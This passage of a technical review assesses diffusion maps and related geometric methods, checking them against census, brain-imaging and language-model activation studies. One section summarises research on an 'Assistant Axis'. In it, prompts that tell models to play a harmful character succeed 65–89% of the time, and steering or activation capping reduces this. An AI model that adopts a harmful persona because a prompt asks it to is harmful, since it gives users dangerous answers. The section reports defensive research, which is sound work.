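The opposite approach is to count a difference between activations as large if it changes what the model does. Mabrok uses the Fisher information metric, a standard measure of how easily one can tell two nearby probability distributions apart. At the final layer, the model gives each token *t* a score *w<sub>t</sub>* · *h* (plus a constant), where *h* is the activation and *w<sub>t</sub>* is the token's unembedding vector, and it converts the scores into probabilities *p*. If *W* is the matrix whose rows are the unembedding vectors, the metric is

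*G(h)* = *W*<sup>T</sup> (diag(*p*) − *pp*<sup>T</sup>) *W*.

A small step *δ* then has squared length *δ*<sup>T</sup>*G(h)δ*, which is the variance of the change in score across tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the only possible next tokens are "good" and "bad", with equal probability, and a step raises the score of "good" by 1. Its squared length is 0.25. If the model gives "good" a probability of 99%, the same step has a squared length of only 0.0099, because it hardly changes the prediction.

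This metric needs no labels and, unlike a map of raw activations, it includes some evidence about which differences the model uses. But it only measures effects on the next token. After the words "The review was written by", the model may be storing the review's verdict for a later sentence, and two activations that differ in that verdict could be almost zero distance apart. Earlier layers would also need a different formula that accounts for all the computation in the layers after them.

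Kiho Park and colleagues (2024) proposed a related method, the causal inner product, designed to make concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently. It multiplies two vectors as *u*<sup>T</sup>*Σ*<sup>−1</sup>*v*, where *Σ* is now the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. Using it amounts to whitening by *Σ*.

Acharya and colleagues tested whether this helps to carry concept directions from one language to another. The baseline finds the rotation that best aligns the two languages' representations. The causal version first whitens both with *Σ*<sup>−1/2</sup>. As a control, they kept the eigenvalues of *Σ* but replaced its eigenvectors with random ones, which applies the same amount of damping to arbitrary directions. Over 17 models and four language pairs, the causal version beat the baseline in 50.3% of comparisons, and the randomised version beat it in 51.0% (*p* = 0.95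 for the difference). The particular directions in *Σ* had no detectable effect, so any benefit came from spectral regularisation, meaning the general damping of large directions.

This is good evidence against whitening activations by *Σ* for that task, but not against every metric based on outputs. If the unembedding vectors are multiplied by *Σ*<sup>−1/2</sup>, the activations must be multiplied by *Σ*<sup>1/2</sup> to keep the scores *w<sub>t</sub>* · *h* the same. The matching squared distance between activations is then (*h* − *h′*)<sup>T</sup>*Σ*(*h* − *h′*), with *Σ* rather than its inverse. Mabrok's formula gives the same result when all tokens are equally likely. So this distance stretches the directions that the whitening in the experiment shrinks.

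The difference matters because Acharya and colleagues found that concept vectors tend to lean towards the low-variance eigenvectors of *Σ*. They computed directions for 27 word-level concepts, such as verb forms and grammatical number, by taking differences of mean activations, and measured how each direction was spread over the eigenvectors. Counting down from the largest eigenvalue, the eigenvectors needed to capture half of a concept vector's squared length account for 93% of the variance of the unembedding vectors on average, compared with 76% for random vectors. By a second measure, which takes the whole spread into account, concept vectors leaned further towards the low-variance directions than matched random ones in 13 of the 17 models, the exceptions being two Llama 3.2 models, Mistral-7B and OLMoE. SAE features and linear probes also leaned that way in the few models where the researchers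 tried them, so the pattern isn't just a product of subtracting means.

These are low-variance directions of the unembedding vectors. Acharya and colleagues didn't measure how much the activations vary along them, so the result doesn't show that a Euclidean diffusion map would miss these concepts. But it does imply that the two metrics based on *Σ* should treat them in opposite ways. A distance that uses *Σ* would bring activations that differ mainly in a word-level concept closer together, because those directions have little effect on the next-token scores. Using *Σ*<sup>−1</sup> instead would move these activations farther apart, but would also amplify any noise in the same directions.

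## Use on census and brain data, checked against outside records

In theory, a diffusion map's leading axes could easily reflect only the sampling or the metric, rather than meaningful variation in the data. This is hard to check with a language model, because nobody knows beforehand what its main axes should be. It is easier with a census, because each axis gives every neighbourhood a number, and a researcher can plot these numbers on a street map, compare them with official records, or visit the neighbourhoods.

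### Students and poverty in Bristol

In *Manifold Cities*, Barter and Gross (2019) argue against selecting variables, because researchers who pick the ones they believe matter will explain everything in terms of those variables and may miss a deeper cause. Their example is the UK's Office for National Statistics, which cut about 1,450 census variables to 60 before sorting areas into types. Barter and Gross object that the 60 reflect expert opinion and leave out most of the data.

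The Bristol census study used all 1,450 variables for 3,490 small areas in and around the city, each with roughly 100 households. It standardised every variable, used 1/distance as the similarity instead of a Gaussian kernel, and kept a link if it was among the ten strongest for either area. It did not correct for density.

The first axis was close to zero nearly everywhere and strongly positive in six patches. Three were university campuses, one was a technology park with university links, and two were the centres of Bristol and Bath, where many students live. The centre of Weston-super-Mare, which has no university, did not have a high value. Barter and Gross then gave each area of Edinburgh the value of the most similar Bristol area, judging similarity by 231 variables they could match between the English and Scottish censuses. The highest values fell on three university campuses. A large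 boarding school also had high values, so the axis didn't pick out only universities.

The second axis matched a council report's list of major social housing estates. One of the 1,450 variables was the number of households renting from the council, so Barter and Gross removed it and ran the analysis again. The result barely changed. They also looked at Knowle West, which lost 5,000 jobs when a factory closed in 1990. Only a moderate share of its households rented from the council, but it was among the areas the axis highlighted most strongly. They concluded that the axis indicates poverty, not just housing type.

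The algorithm had no information about location, so these matches are good evidence that the axes aren't noise. But the matching was mostly by eye and concentrated on places with extreme values. Beier repeated the analysis with 3,634 areas, 1,770 variables, a Gaussian kernel and the same ten neighbours, and compared each axis with every variable. The first axis had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with the share of students, but over 0.88 with the share of people holding higher school certificates. The areas at the top of the axis are full of students, but the axis still follows education along the rest of its length, where there are few students. Beier's second axis agreed with the original. Its rank correlation was 0.83 with car ownership and −0.79 with the lowest social grade.

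Beier also found that the order of the two axes depends on the number of neighbours. With ten, education comes first. With 30, education and wealth both run diagonally across the map, so neither has an axis to itself. With every link kept, wealth comes first. So the claim that students, or education, explain the most about Bristol depends on this setting. PCA also found both variables. Its first component had a rank correlation of 0.85 with car ownership, and its second 0.86 with school certificates. A linear method was therefore enough to find the axes, which Barter and Gross had described as complex non-linear combinations of census statistics.

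### Colleges, prisons and military bases

In *Mathematical construction of a low-bias high-resolution deprivation index for the United States*, Ghafourian, Brazil and Gross (2020) applied nearly the same algorithm to 1,385 variables describing 73,057 census tracts. They wanted a measure of deprivation that would be hard to manipulate for political ends. The first axis highlighted universities, the second prisons and detention centres, and the third military bases, while deprivation appeared only on the fourth.

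The first three axes are localised, meaning that a few tracts have large values and the rest are close to zero. The scaling of the coordinates explains the pattern. Suppose a random walker spends a fraction *f* of its time in a small, nearly isolated group, and the axis has one value inside the group and another outside. A diffusion coordinate has mean 0 and mean square 1, so those values must be

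√((1 − *f*)/*f*) inside and −√(*f*/(1 − *f*)) outside.

If *f* is 0.1%, the values are 31.6 inside the group and −0.03 outside it, so the axis is effectively a yes-or-no label for one tract in a thousand. It comes first because very few links connect the group to other tracts. A map of a language model's activations could likewise begin with axes for computer code and a rare language, and a variable that matters for most of the text might come only after them.

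Xiu and Chen (2023), in *Unravelling the variations of the society of England and Wales*, measure localisation with the inverse participation ratio, a quantity from physics. For an eigenvector scaled to length 1, it is the sum of the fourth powers of the entries. It equals 1 if only one point has a nonzero entry, and 1/*m* if *m* points have nonzero entries of equal size and the rest are zero. The ratio takes little computation, and a researcher could use it to detect an axis that depends on, for example, only 50 activations out of 100,000.

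Ghafourian and colleagues chose the fourth axis by looking at maps and hypothesized that it measured deprivation. To test this, they compared it with an existing income-based index for Los Angeles County and found a rank correlation of 0.84. The county has more than 2,000 tracts, so picking the best of four axes could hardly produce such a high correlation by chance. PCA reached 0.58, but the appendix shows only its first component, so it seems that only the diffusion map's axis was picked for its resemblance to deprivation. A later PCA component might have done better, as in Bristol, where the second component corresponded to education.

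The name also fits the middle of the axis better than its ends. Ghafourian and colleagues list survey figures for the ten tracts at each extreme:

| | Ten "most deprived" tracts | Ten "least deprived" tracts |
|---|---|---|
| Adults with a bachelor's degree | 0–12% | 22–62% |
| People aged 16 and over in the labour force | 52–74% | 7–25% |
| Median household income | $8,810–$69,688 | $22,813–$72,625 |

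Median income is about $52,600 in the "most deprived" group and $36,500 in the other. Ghafourian and colleagues acknowledge that income doesn't separate the groups, and argue that the axis captures something common to several forms of deprivation. They also mention that retirement homes are common at the affluent end. An axis running from retirement communities to crowded working households would fit these 20 tracts at least as well. It would also be unsurprising, because the 2010 census asked about age, household type and home ownership, but not about income or education.

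### Does the method add no bias of its own?

Both papers claim that diffusion maps introduce no bias beyond what is already in the census. This has some merit, since nobody chose poverty as a target in Bristol and there are few settings to adjust. Ghafourian and colleagues add that even an expert couldn't adjust them to get a particular result. It would certainly be hard to make one chosen tract look poorer without changing the data.

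But the researchers made choices that affected the axes. The US census data had over 8,500 columns per tract, and Ghafourian and colleagues removed every column that involved race, which left 1,385. This precaution against racial bias may well have been right, but it meant selecting variables by subject and discarding about five in six, although they write that their method doesn't select particular columns.

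The census also gives some subjects more weight than others. After standardisation, every column adds on average 2 to the squared distance between two areas, so a subject with 40 columns counts 40 times as much as one with a single column. Barter and Gross acknowledge that students may have come first because they answer so many questions alike. Beier tried to remove this effect by reducing the data to ten principal components before computing the map. Education and wealth were still the two leading variables, so repeated questions can't be the whole explanation.

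A single column can matter a lot if its values are nearly all-or-nothing. Beier's third axis had Welsh areas at one end because the data included a few places across the border, and this pattern disappeared when Beier deleted the column for Welsh identity. Standardising makes rare traits count for more. If 1% of areas have a trait and the rest lack it, the squared difference between an area with it and one without is 1/(0.01 × 0.99), or 101, which is about as much as 50 ordinary columns contribute. Whitening activations would magnify a rarely active feature in the same way.

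The choice of region matters too. Xiu and Chen mapped all 181,408 areas of England and Wales, using rank correlation between areas as the similarity. Students, or education, no longer came first:

| Study | First axis | Second axis | Third axis | Fourth axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barter and Gross, Bristol | Students | Poverty | – | – |
| Beier, Bristol | School education | Wealth | Welsh or non-British identity | No clear name |
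| Xiu and Chen, England and Wales | Urbanisation | Education | Prisons | Military sites |
| Ghafourian and colleagues, United States | Universities | Prisons | Military bases | Deprivation |

Xiu and Chen found universities on the sixth axis. They changed both the region and the similarity measure, so the reason for the difference isn't clear, but both changes were the researchers' decisions. They nevertheless describe the method as intrinsically objective. It would be more accurate to say that researchers using a diffusion map don't have to name the variable they are looking for, but they still influence which one comes first.

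### The main gradient of the cortex

Neuroscientists have used diffusion maps far more widely, and have had better outside evidence to check them against. Margulies, Ghosh and colleagues (2016), in *Situating the default-mode network along a principal gradient of macroscale cortical organization*, used an hour of resting brain scans from each of 820 healthy adults. Their data points were 91,282 brain locations, each described by how its activity correlated with activity everywhere else. The map therefore orders brain locations rather than moments of brain activity. A map of a language model's activations orders inputs, so the equivalent of this brain map would be a map of the model's neurons.

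The main axis, called the principal gradient, runs from regions for vision, hearing, touch and movement to the default-mode network, a set of regions involved in memory, daydreaming and thinking about other people. The second axis separates vision from the other senses and movement. Both fit a hierarchy that the neurologist Marsel Mesulam proposed in 1998, in which separate senses feed into shared regions that handle more abstract information.

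Margulies and colleagues checked the gradient by running the algorithm on data from macaque monkeys, in which anatomists had traced the nerve fibres directly, and got a similar main axis. They also used a database of published brain-imaging results to find which of 24 topics were associated with each part of the gradient. Eye movements and motor tasks were at one end, and social cognition and autobiographical memory were at the other. These two checks are strong because the evidence came from different experiments. A third comparison, with seven known brain networks, is weaker because those networks also came from correlations in resting scans.

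Later studies have reproduced the gradient. The first axis in *Gradients of structure–function tethering across neocortex* (2019) closely resembled the original, as did the one from the placebo condition in *Methylphenidate reorganizes cortical hierarchy through dopaminergic modulation* (2025). *Microstructural and functional gradients are increasingly dissociated in transmodal cortices* compared the functional gradient with gradients in the physical structure of brain tissue. The correlation was 0.52 when structure was measured from MRI scans and 0.31 when it was measured from tissue sections. *Hierarchical fluctuation shapes a dynamic flow linked to states of consciousness* recomputed the gradient from a later data release by the same project that had supplied the original scans, so its result is less independent. Some researchers now use the published axes as a ready-made coordinate system,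 as in *Emotion regulation success involves systematic gradient-based reconfigurations of large-scale activation patterns* (2026).

### Gradients from random noise

Smooth data can produce a gradient without any meaningful organisation behind it. In *Connectopic mapping techniques do not reflect functional gradients in the brain*, Watson and Andrews (2023) replaced brain recordings of 15 people watching *Forrest Gump* with random noise of the same mean and variance. They then applied two routine processing steps: smoothing, which averages each location with its neighbours, and interpolation, which transfers the data to a standard brain. Either step alone produced gradients within many individual brain regions that looked very similar to those from the real recordings, although the two sets differed statistically in some cases.

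Smoothing would produce a tidy gradient in almost any brain region, because it gives neighbouring locations a shared signal. Each location's closest matches in the data are then the ones beside it in the brain, so the random walk moves across the region itself, and its slowest patterns are long waves from one side to the other.

Gradients across the whole brain were less vulnerable to this, which is reassuring about the principal gradient. Its shape is reassuring too, because the default-mode network consists of several widely separated regions, and local smoothing can't make distant regions alike. But Watson and Andrews also found that reproducing the published whole-brain gradients depended closely on details of the analysis. The smoothness problem also weakens another of Margulies and colleagues' checks. They found that the gradient falls with distance along the cortex from seven default-mode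 locations, and that a straight line accounts for 55% of the variation, but we should expect some relationship with distance in any smooth data.

PCA has a similar problem. Maxwell Shinn showed in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) that smooth or slightly shifted signals produce wave-like components even when nothing in the data oscillates. A worked example in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (2016) shows how. Suppose every neuron responds with the same bump *z(t)*, but neuron *i* has strength *a<sub>i</sub>* and a small time shift *τ<sub>i</sub>*. Its response is

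*a<sub>i</sub> z(t + τ<sub>i</sub>)* ≈ *a<sub>i</sub> z(t)* + *a<sub>i</sub> τ<sub>i</sub> z′(t)*.

Although there is only one signal, PCA finds a second component shaped roughly like its slope, *z′(t)*, and further components with more waves. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), a commentary on Shinn's paper, warns that plots of such components often have shapes that seem easy to interpret. Dyer and Kording conclude that any result from dimensionality reduction fits "a large family of potential realities". The harmonics and horseshoes of diffusion maps are closely related to these waves.

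Activations may also change gradually from one token to the next, so the leading axis of a map built from a few long documents could just follow position in the text. Watson and Andrews' control would test for this too, by running the same analysis on artificial activations that are as smooth as the real ones but have no content, and checking whether the axis still appears.

### How an axis gets its name

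Most of the axis names in these studies came from inspection, which means looking at the points with extreme values and asking what they have in common. Massing, Fahimipour and colleagues (2023) used a more systematic method in *Quantification of metabolic niche occupancy dynamics in a Baltic Sea bacterial community*. They mapped 4,265 bacterial genomes by which of 15,361 genes each one contained, then tested which genes were over-represented at the ends of each axis, correcting for the number of tests. A language-model researcher could do the same with words or topics. Inspection suits a localised axis, which distinguishes only the points at its extremes. It can mislead on a gradual axis, as it did with Bristol's students.

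Correlating an axis with known variables uses every point, but the result can depend on the type of correlation. Beier's third axis had an ordinary correlation of 0.87 with Welsh identity but a rank correlation of 0.21, because a handful of Welsh areas accounted for nearly all of the ordinary correlation. The axis also had Welsh areas at one end and areas with few British residents at the other, so no single variable could have described it. Beier could not find clear names for the later axes.

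It is also easy to read too much into weak correlations. Xiu and Chen's third axis had a correlation of 0.855 with the number of people living in prisons and detention centres, which is strong enough to name the axis. They also interpreted its correlations with having no qualifications, routine jobs and "fair" health, and concluded that the axis marks "societal instability". Those correlations were only 0.10 to 0.13, so each accounts for less than 2% of the variation.

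A more formal method is regression on a dictionary of candidate functions, which Samson Koelle and colleagues developed in *Manifold Coordinates with Physical Meaning*. The researcher lists functions *g<sub>1</sub>*, *g<sub>2</sub>*, … that might explain the map. For a simulated molecule, these could be the angles of rotation about its chemical bonds. If a coordinate *ψ* depends on some of them in any smooth way, however non-linear, then the chain rule gives

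∇*ψ* = Σ<sub>j</sub> *b<sub>j</sub>* ∇*g<sub>j</sub>*

at every point, where the coefficients *b<sub>j</sub>* can vary from point to point. The method estimates these gradients along the manifold and fits the coefficients with a penalty that removes a function from all points at once unless it is needed. What remains is a short list of functions that together account for the coordinates.

Unlike correlation, this method can find that an axis depends on two variables jointly, and it assigns a harmonic to the same function as the original axis because their gradients point along the same line. However, it can only choose from functions someone has listed, and it needs to know how each one changes along the manifold. That is straightforward for a bond angle, but a label such as "sarcastic" belongs to a text and has no gradient in activation space. A researcher could use a probe's score instead,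 since the gradient of *w · h + b* is *w*, but would then name the axis using concepts chosen in advance.

### What activations lack

Barter and Gross could test whether "students" was the right name for their axis because universities can be located without the census. They had campus locations, a council report and a second city for comparison. They also walked through one district and asked residents about the history of its buildings. Margulies and colleagues had nerve-fibre tracings from another species. In each case, somebody had collected the outside record for another purpose, without knowing what the axis would look like.

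Activations come with much less outside information than census or brain data. Researchers have the input text, the model's output and whatever labels a person or another model attaches to them. With these they can check whether an axis tracks language, subject or position in the text, which are facts about the text, but not whether it deserves a name such as "uncertainty" or "intention to deceive", which describes the model's internal state. A text that sounds uncertain is only indirect evidence about that state, as is what a model writes about itself. If the name came from reading the texts at the two ends of the axis, labelling more texts for the same quality mainly tests whether people read them consistently.

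## Direct trials on the activations of neural networks

A network's loss, a measure of its errors, is calculated independently of any map of its hidden layers, so researchers can check whether the map changes when the loss does during training. Early work with diffusion methods used the loss in this way. Later trials on language models have mostly relied on labels that a researcher attached to the prompts.

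### Maps of units and whole networks

*Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks* (Gigante, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2019) introduced M-PHATE, which adapts PHATE to networks in training. Each point in the map represents one hidden unit after one epoch (a pass through the training data), described by the unit's activations on a fixed sample of images. M-PHATE rescales these activations to mean 0 and variance 1, because their original scale is partly a convention. It then links each unit only to similar units in the same epoch and to itself in other epochs.

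They tried this on a network with three layers of 64 units that learned to classify handwritten digits. In one test, they checked whether units moved quickly in the picture when the validation loss (the loss on images kept out of training) changed quickly. The table gives the rank correlations for PHATE, diffusion maps and two other non-linear methods: Isomap, which measures distances along a graph of near neighbours, and t-SNE, which makes pictures much like UMAP's.

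| Method | Ordinary links | M-PHATE's restricted links |
|---|---|---|
| PHATE | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Diffusion map | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| Isomap | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| t-SNE | −0.04 | 0.33 |

The links mattered more than the choice between PHATE and the diffusion map. The researchers used the restricted links to specify which points were the same unit at different times. Without this information, the diffusion map barely followed the loss.

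Gigante and colleagues also trained networks on five tasks in a row to study why networks forget earlier ones. They grouped the units by their positions in the picture before and after each change of task, and measured how well the two groupings agreed. Over nine combinations of task type and training method, agreement correlated at about −0.94 with the final validation loss, so networks that kept their structure tended to forget less. But most of this correlation comes from the hardest task type, which had much higher losses and much lower agreement than the others. Among the three networks with the easiest task type, the order was reversed, and the one with the least agreement (0.716) had the lowest loss (0.042).

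Another experiment compared eight networks that differed in how much they memorised their training data. The more spread out the units were in the map, the smaller the gap between validation and training loss, with a rank correlation of −0.98. The correlation was still −0.95 with maps built from training images alone. If this holds for more than eight small networks, the spread of the units could reveal memorisation without held-out data.

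*Multiway Multislice PHATE* (Xie, Kohler-Voinov and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a state forward. Each point in the map is one unit at one time step in one epoch. The main example is a 20-unit network that learned to predict the direction of a monkey's reach from recordings of its neurons. Between epochs 30 and 90, the units at late time steps spread further apart in the map, while accuracy rose and then levelled off. This matched the results of linear probes, which showed that late time steps held more stable information about the direction.

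Xie and colleagues then used the map to make a prediction about the units' function. Some units kept distinguishing between time steps throughout training, while others stopped. They built a separate network from each group, and the one made of time-sensitive units was much more accurate. This is better evidence than a resemblance between two curves because it shows that the two groups differ in what they can do.

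The points in a diffusion map can also be whole networks. In *Exploring the Manifold of Neural Networks Using Diffusion Geometry*, Abel, Steindl and colleagues (2024) computed a random walk over the same test images for each of 200 small digit classifiers, and treated two networks as similar if their transition matrices were similar. In the resulting PHATE map, the ten most accurate networks were 8% as far apart as networks were on average. When they compared raw distances between activations instead, the figure was 23%. All 200 networks started from the same initial weights and differed only in their training settings, which may partly explain why the most accurate ones were similar.

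These studies used the spread, grouping and nearness of points, and didn't interpret any axis. PHATE's axes have no individual meanings anyway, so the results give little evidence about whether the leading coordinates of a diffusion map match variables that people would recognise.

### Months and arithmetic in Gemma

Lukas Bongartz tried to interpret the coordinates themselves in *Diffusion Geometry for LLM internals*, an undated web page that was available by June 2026. The method links nearest neighbours with an adaptive kernel and normalises only the rows. Bongartz writes that the walk converges to the Laplace–Beltrami operator, but with this kernel the limit still depends somewhat on the sampling density.

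The first trial used 30 prompt templates with each of the 12 months. Bongartz ran them through Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 26 layers, and recorded the activation at the last token. PCA arranged the months in a circle by layer 4, as expected from how month names occur together in text. The diffusion coordinates also gave a less regular circle, but only in later layers.

Bongartz explains that PCA can find the circle once it dominates the overall variance, while a random walk can find it only if each month's activations are closest to those of adjacent months. The number of neighbours could matter too, because each activation has only 29 others for the same month. If those are its nearest neighbours, a graph with fewer than 30 links per point has no links between months, and the walk can't find a circle. In early layers, activations might instead be closest to others from the same template,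 which would hide the months.

Bongartz also tested sentences with "may" as a verb, using the Nyström extension to place them on the map of months. They formed a tight cluster near the centre of the circle, well away from the month of May. This suggests that the model's activations for the verb aren't especially close to those for the month. But the extension averages the coordinates of the original points, so any point roughly equally far from all 12 months will end up near the centre.

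The second trial compared addition, multiplication and exponentiation, with operands from 3 to 6 and ten templates such as "The answer to … is". At layer 20, the three operations overlapped in the first two PCA components but formed three well-separated clusters in the first two diffusion coordinates. Bongartz measured the separation with the F-ratio,

*F* = [*SS<sub>B</sub>* / (*k* − 1)] / [*SS<sub>W</sub>* / (*N* − *k*)],

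where *k* is the number of categories and *N* the number of points. *SS<sub>B</sub>* adds up, for every point, the squared distance from its category's mean to the overall mean, and *SS<sub>W</sub>* adds up the squared distances from each point to its category's mean. The diffusion map had the higher F-ratio in nearly every layer, with the largest advantage in the early ones.

### What the F-ratio measures

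The F-ratio rises when a method tightens clusters, even if the clusters were already easy to tell apart. The two parallel rows of ten points used earlier to compare PCA with diffusion maps show this if each row is treated as a category. In the original plane, *SS<sub>B</sub>* is 45 and *SS<sub>W</sub>* is 165, so *F* = 45 / (165/18) = 4.9. PCA gives the same *F* because it only rotates the plane. In the first two diffusion coordinates, with *ε* = 1 and *α* = 0, *F* is about 18 after one step of the walk and nearly 250 after 50 steps, although a straight line separates the rows perfectly in all of these cases, including the original plane.

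The first diffusion coordinate is almost constant within each row, so nearly all the spread within rows comes from the second. Adding diffusion steps shrinks the second coordinate faster than the first, so *F* rises without limit. A diffusion map can therefore score higher than PCA on this measure without containing any more information about the categories.

The high F-ratio still suggests that prompts with the same operation tend to be neighbours, because a diffusion map can tighten a group only if its members are already well connected. It would be fairer to compare the methods by training a simple classifier on the first few coordinates from each and measuring its accuracy on prompts with new templates and operands.

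Separate clusters also don't show that Gemma represents the operations themselves. Each prompt specifies its operation, so the last token could just carry a copy of that part of the text. The clusters could also partly reflect the size of the answer, since sums of these operands run from 6 to 12, products from 9 to 36, and powers from 27 to 46,656. Prompts with overlapping ranges of answers would help separate these explanations.

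### The Assistant Axis

Bongartz's third and largest trial follows *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a study of the characters that language models can play. Lu and colleagues had three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, under five different instructions. A judge model removed answers that didn't express the role. Lu and colleagues then averaged the activations for each role at a middle layer and applied PCA to the averages.

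The first component ran from fantastical or dramatic characters, such as bards, to roles such as evaluator and reviewer. The models' default assistant character was very close to one end. The order of the roles was similar across the models, with correlations above 0.92 between every pair of models.

PCA needed no labels for this, but the researchers had deliberately varied the role, so a leading axis about roles isn't surprising. In ordinary chats, all the persona components together accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variance in activations. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their list of roles is probably incomplete. For most of their experiments, they replaced the first component with a labelled direction called the Assistant Axis, which is the default assistant's average activation minus the average activation during role-play. They recommend this direction because the first component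 may not have the same meaning in every model.

They then tested the axis by changing the models' activations. Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to claim another identity, and steering towards it reduced harmful answers to prompts that told the models to play a harmful character. Without steering, those prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time.

A gentler method, activation capping, changes an activation only if its position on the axis falls below a threshold. It reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the threshold by trying many settings on the same tests, so the figure may be a little high. But the axis clearly affects behaviour, and PCA had found a direction close to it without labels.

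### Diffusion coordinates for 21 personas

Bongartz used Llama 3.1 70B with 20 roles and the default assistant, and sorted these 21 roles into assistant-like, intermediate and role-playing categories. Each answer had up to 128 tokens. Bongartz scaled the activations to length 1, randomly sampled 3,000 of them, and linked each to its 64 nearest neighbours. For comparison, the first component of a PCA on the 21 role averages at layer 40 explained over 40% of the variance and separated the assistant-like roles from the role-playing ones.

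At layer 50, the first diffusion coordinate separated the personas in much the same way, with the intermediate roles in between. Its eigenvalue was about 0.83, so differences along it fade quickly, over about 1/(1 − 0.83), or six, steps of the walk. If the personas formed two equal groups with no other structure, the eigenvalue would be 1 − 2*p*, where *p* is the chance of changing groups at each step, and 0.83 would mean that about one step in twelve changes groups. The personas therefore seem to form a gradient or overlapping groups more than separate clusters.

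Bongartz then computed the F-ratio of the three categories for each of 20 coordinates in each of 80 layers. The categories were most distinct on the third coordinate from about layer 20 to 40, and on the first coordinate from about layer 40 to 65. Bongartz interprets this as a change from a fine-scale feature to a large-scale one.

In 1,600 comparisons, some high F-ratios will occur by chance, and the category labels helped to pick out the axis and layers to show. But the persona signal stayed on the first axis for about 25 layers in a row, so someone who had decided beforehand to look only at the first axis of a layer in the second half of the network would probably have found it too. The persona signal is the project's best evidence that a leading diffusion coordinate can match something recognisable.

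The change from the third coordinate to the first is harder to interpret. The third coordinate already separated the categories from about layer 20, so the activations contained the information well before the separation on the first coordinate, which Bongartz describes as appearing abruptly around layers 35 to 40. Two coordinates can also swap places after a small change if their eigenvalues are close. It would help to know what the first two coordinates represented in the earlier layers.

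The persona axis could also be an axis of writing style. In the sample answers on the page, the default assistant and the reviewer use bold headings, while the hermit begins with a stage direction and continues in poetic prose. Activations recorded while the model writes these answers will reflect the text as well as the character. Giving the model identical text under different role instructions would test whether the axis still separates the roles.

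PCA also seems to have been run on 21 averages, while the diffusion map used 3,000 individual activations. Averaging removes most of the variation between tokens, so it is hard to tell how much of any difference in the results comes from the methods themselves. Bongartz did not test on new roles or steer along a diffusion coordinate. He notes that the finer patterns may be artefacts of the small sample of 21 roles, and that confirming them would take a larger set. This applies especially to the second coordinate, which spread out the assistant-like roles more than PCA did but has no clear name.

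### Whether the personas lie on a curved surface

Bongartz also argues that the personas lie on a curved manifold, because on a flat one the diffusion distance between two roles would be proportional to the Euclidean distance. Pairs of roles that were 0.25 to 0.35 apart in Euclidean distance had diffusion distances from 0.3 to over 1.5, and these were generally shorter for pairs in the same category.

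But diffusion distance also depends on where the points are dense. The two parallel rows lie in a flat plane. Two points three places apart near the middle of one row have a Euclidean distance of 3, and so do two points directly opposite each other in different rows. After 100 steps with *ε* = 1, the diffusion distance is about 0.13 for the first pair and 1.95 for the second. Dense clusters of similar personas in flat space could therefore produce the pattern that Bongartz found.

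Scaling every activation to length 1 is sensible, because a few very long vectors can hide the structure among the rest. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) found such vectors at the first token in both GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B. But scaling also makes the question of curvature harder to settle, because vectors of length 1 all lie on a sphere, so some curvature is there by construction. Bongartz could test for additional curvature by generating artificial points with the same cluster centres and spreads but no other curvature, scaling them the same way, and comparing the two distances again.

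*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) compared linear and non-linear geometry more directly, using emotions, and found little difference. Choi and Weber gave Reddit comments to Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B and prompted the models to choose an emotion from a list. For every pair of emotions, they trained a classifier on the activations and used its accuracy as the distance. They then arranged the emotions with classical multidimensional scaling, which preserves straight-line distances, and with Isomap, which measures distance along paths through near neighbours.

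In the 1990s, psychologists collected ratings of how pleasant and how exciting people found various words. The two-dimensional arrangement of emotions matched these ratings better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32. In a repeat with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, it matched in 34 of 80 layers.

Choi and Weber used a score called trustworthiness to measure how well each method preserved local neighbourhoods. With one dimension, Isomap scored higher than the linear method by 0.155 in Gemma and 0.099 in Mistral. With two to eight dimensions, neither method led by more than about 0.03. Choi and Weber suggest that the emotions form a V, with neutral at the point and strong positive and negative emotions at the ends. Isomap can straighten the V into one line, but a linear method can also show it if given two coordinates. They conclude that the emotions' geometry is "almost Euclidean".

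This doesn't settle the question for personas, or for language models in general. The data points were only 20 emotions in Gemma and 16 in Mistral, and the researchers used only comments that the model had classified correctly, fewer than one in five. People had also chosen and labelled the emotions. Choi and Weber report that their main findings hold with cosine distance, which needs no classifier, but the labels still determine which activations are grouped together. Even so, anyone who claims that a curved method reveals something in activations should first check whether a linear method with one more dimension would reveal it too.

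Other studies use related mathematics for different purposes. *Spectral Journey* (2025) examines a transformer that learned to find shortest paths in graphs. The model's internal vectors for a graph's edges were strongly correlated with coordinates from the slowest patterns on the line graph, in which each edge of the original becomes a point. The researchers applied the spectral method to the known graph, but only PCA to the activations. *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology* (2026) connects the residual stream of a vision-language model to Laplacian eigenmaps. It uses the theory both to describe the representation and to shape it, by penalising activations that vary too sharply between neighbouring parts of a scene.

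### Moving layers between models

The newest trial does include an intervention. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method used to find the brain's principal gradient. Each point in its diffusion map is a site inside the model rather than an input. The researchers recorded activations at 11 sites in each layer while the model read mathematics problems, then compared every pair of sites with centred kernel alignment (CKA). This score is high when tokens that have similar activations at one site also have similar activations at the other. The diffusion map then gave each site a position on a leading axis.

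Lee, Yu and colleagues did this for six pairs of models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, each pair consisting of a base model and a version with extra training in reasoning. The axis had a similar overall shape in both versions, but a few neighbouring layers had moved more than the rest. They copied the weights of those layers from the reasoning model into a third version of the same model, trained to follow instructions, without any further training.

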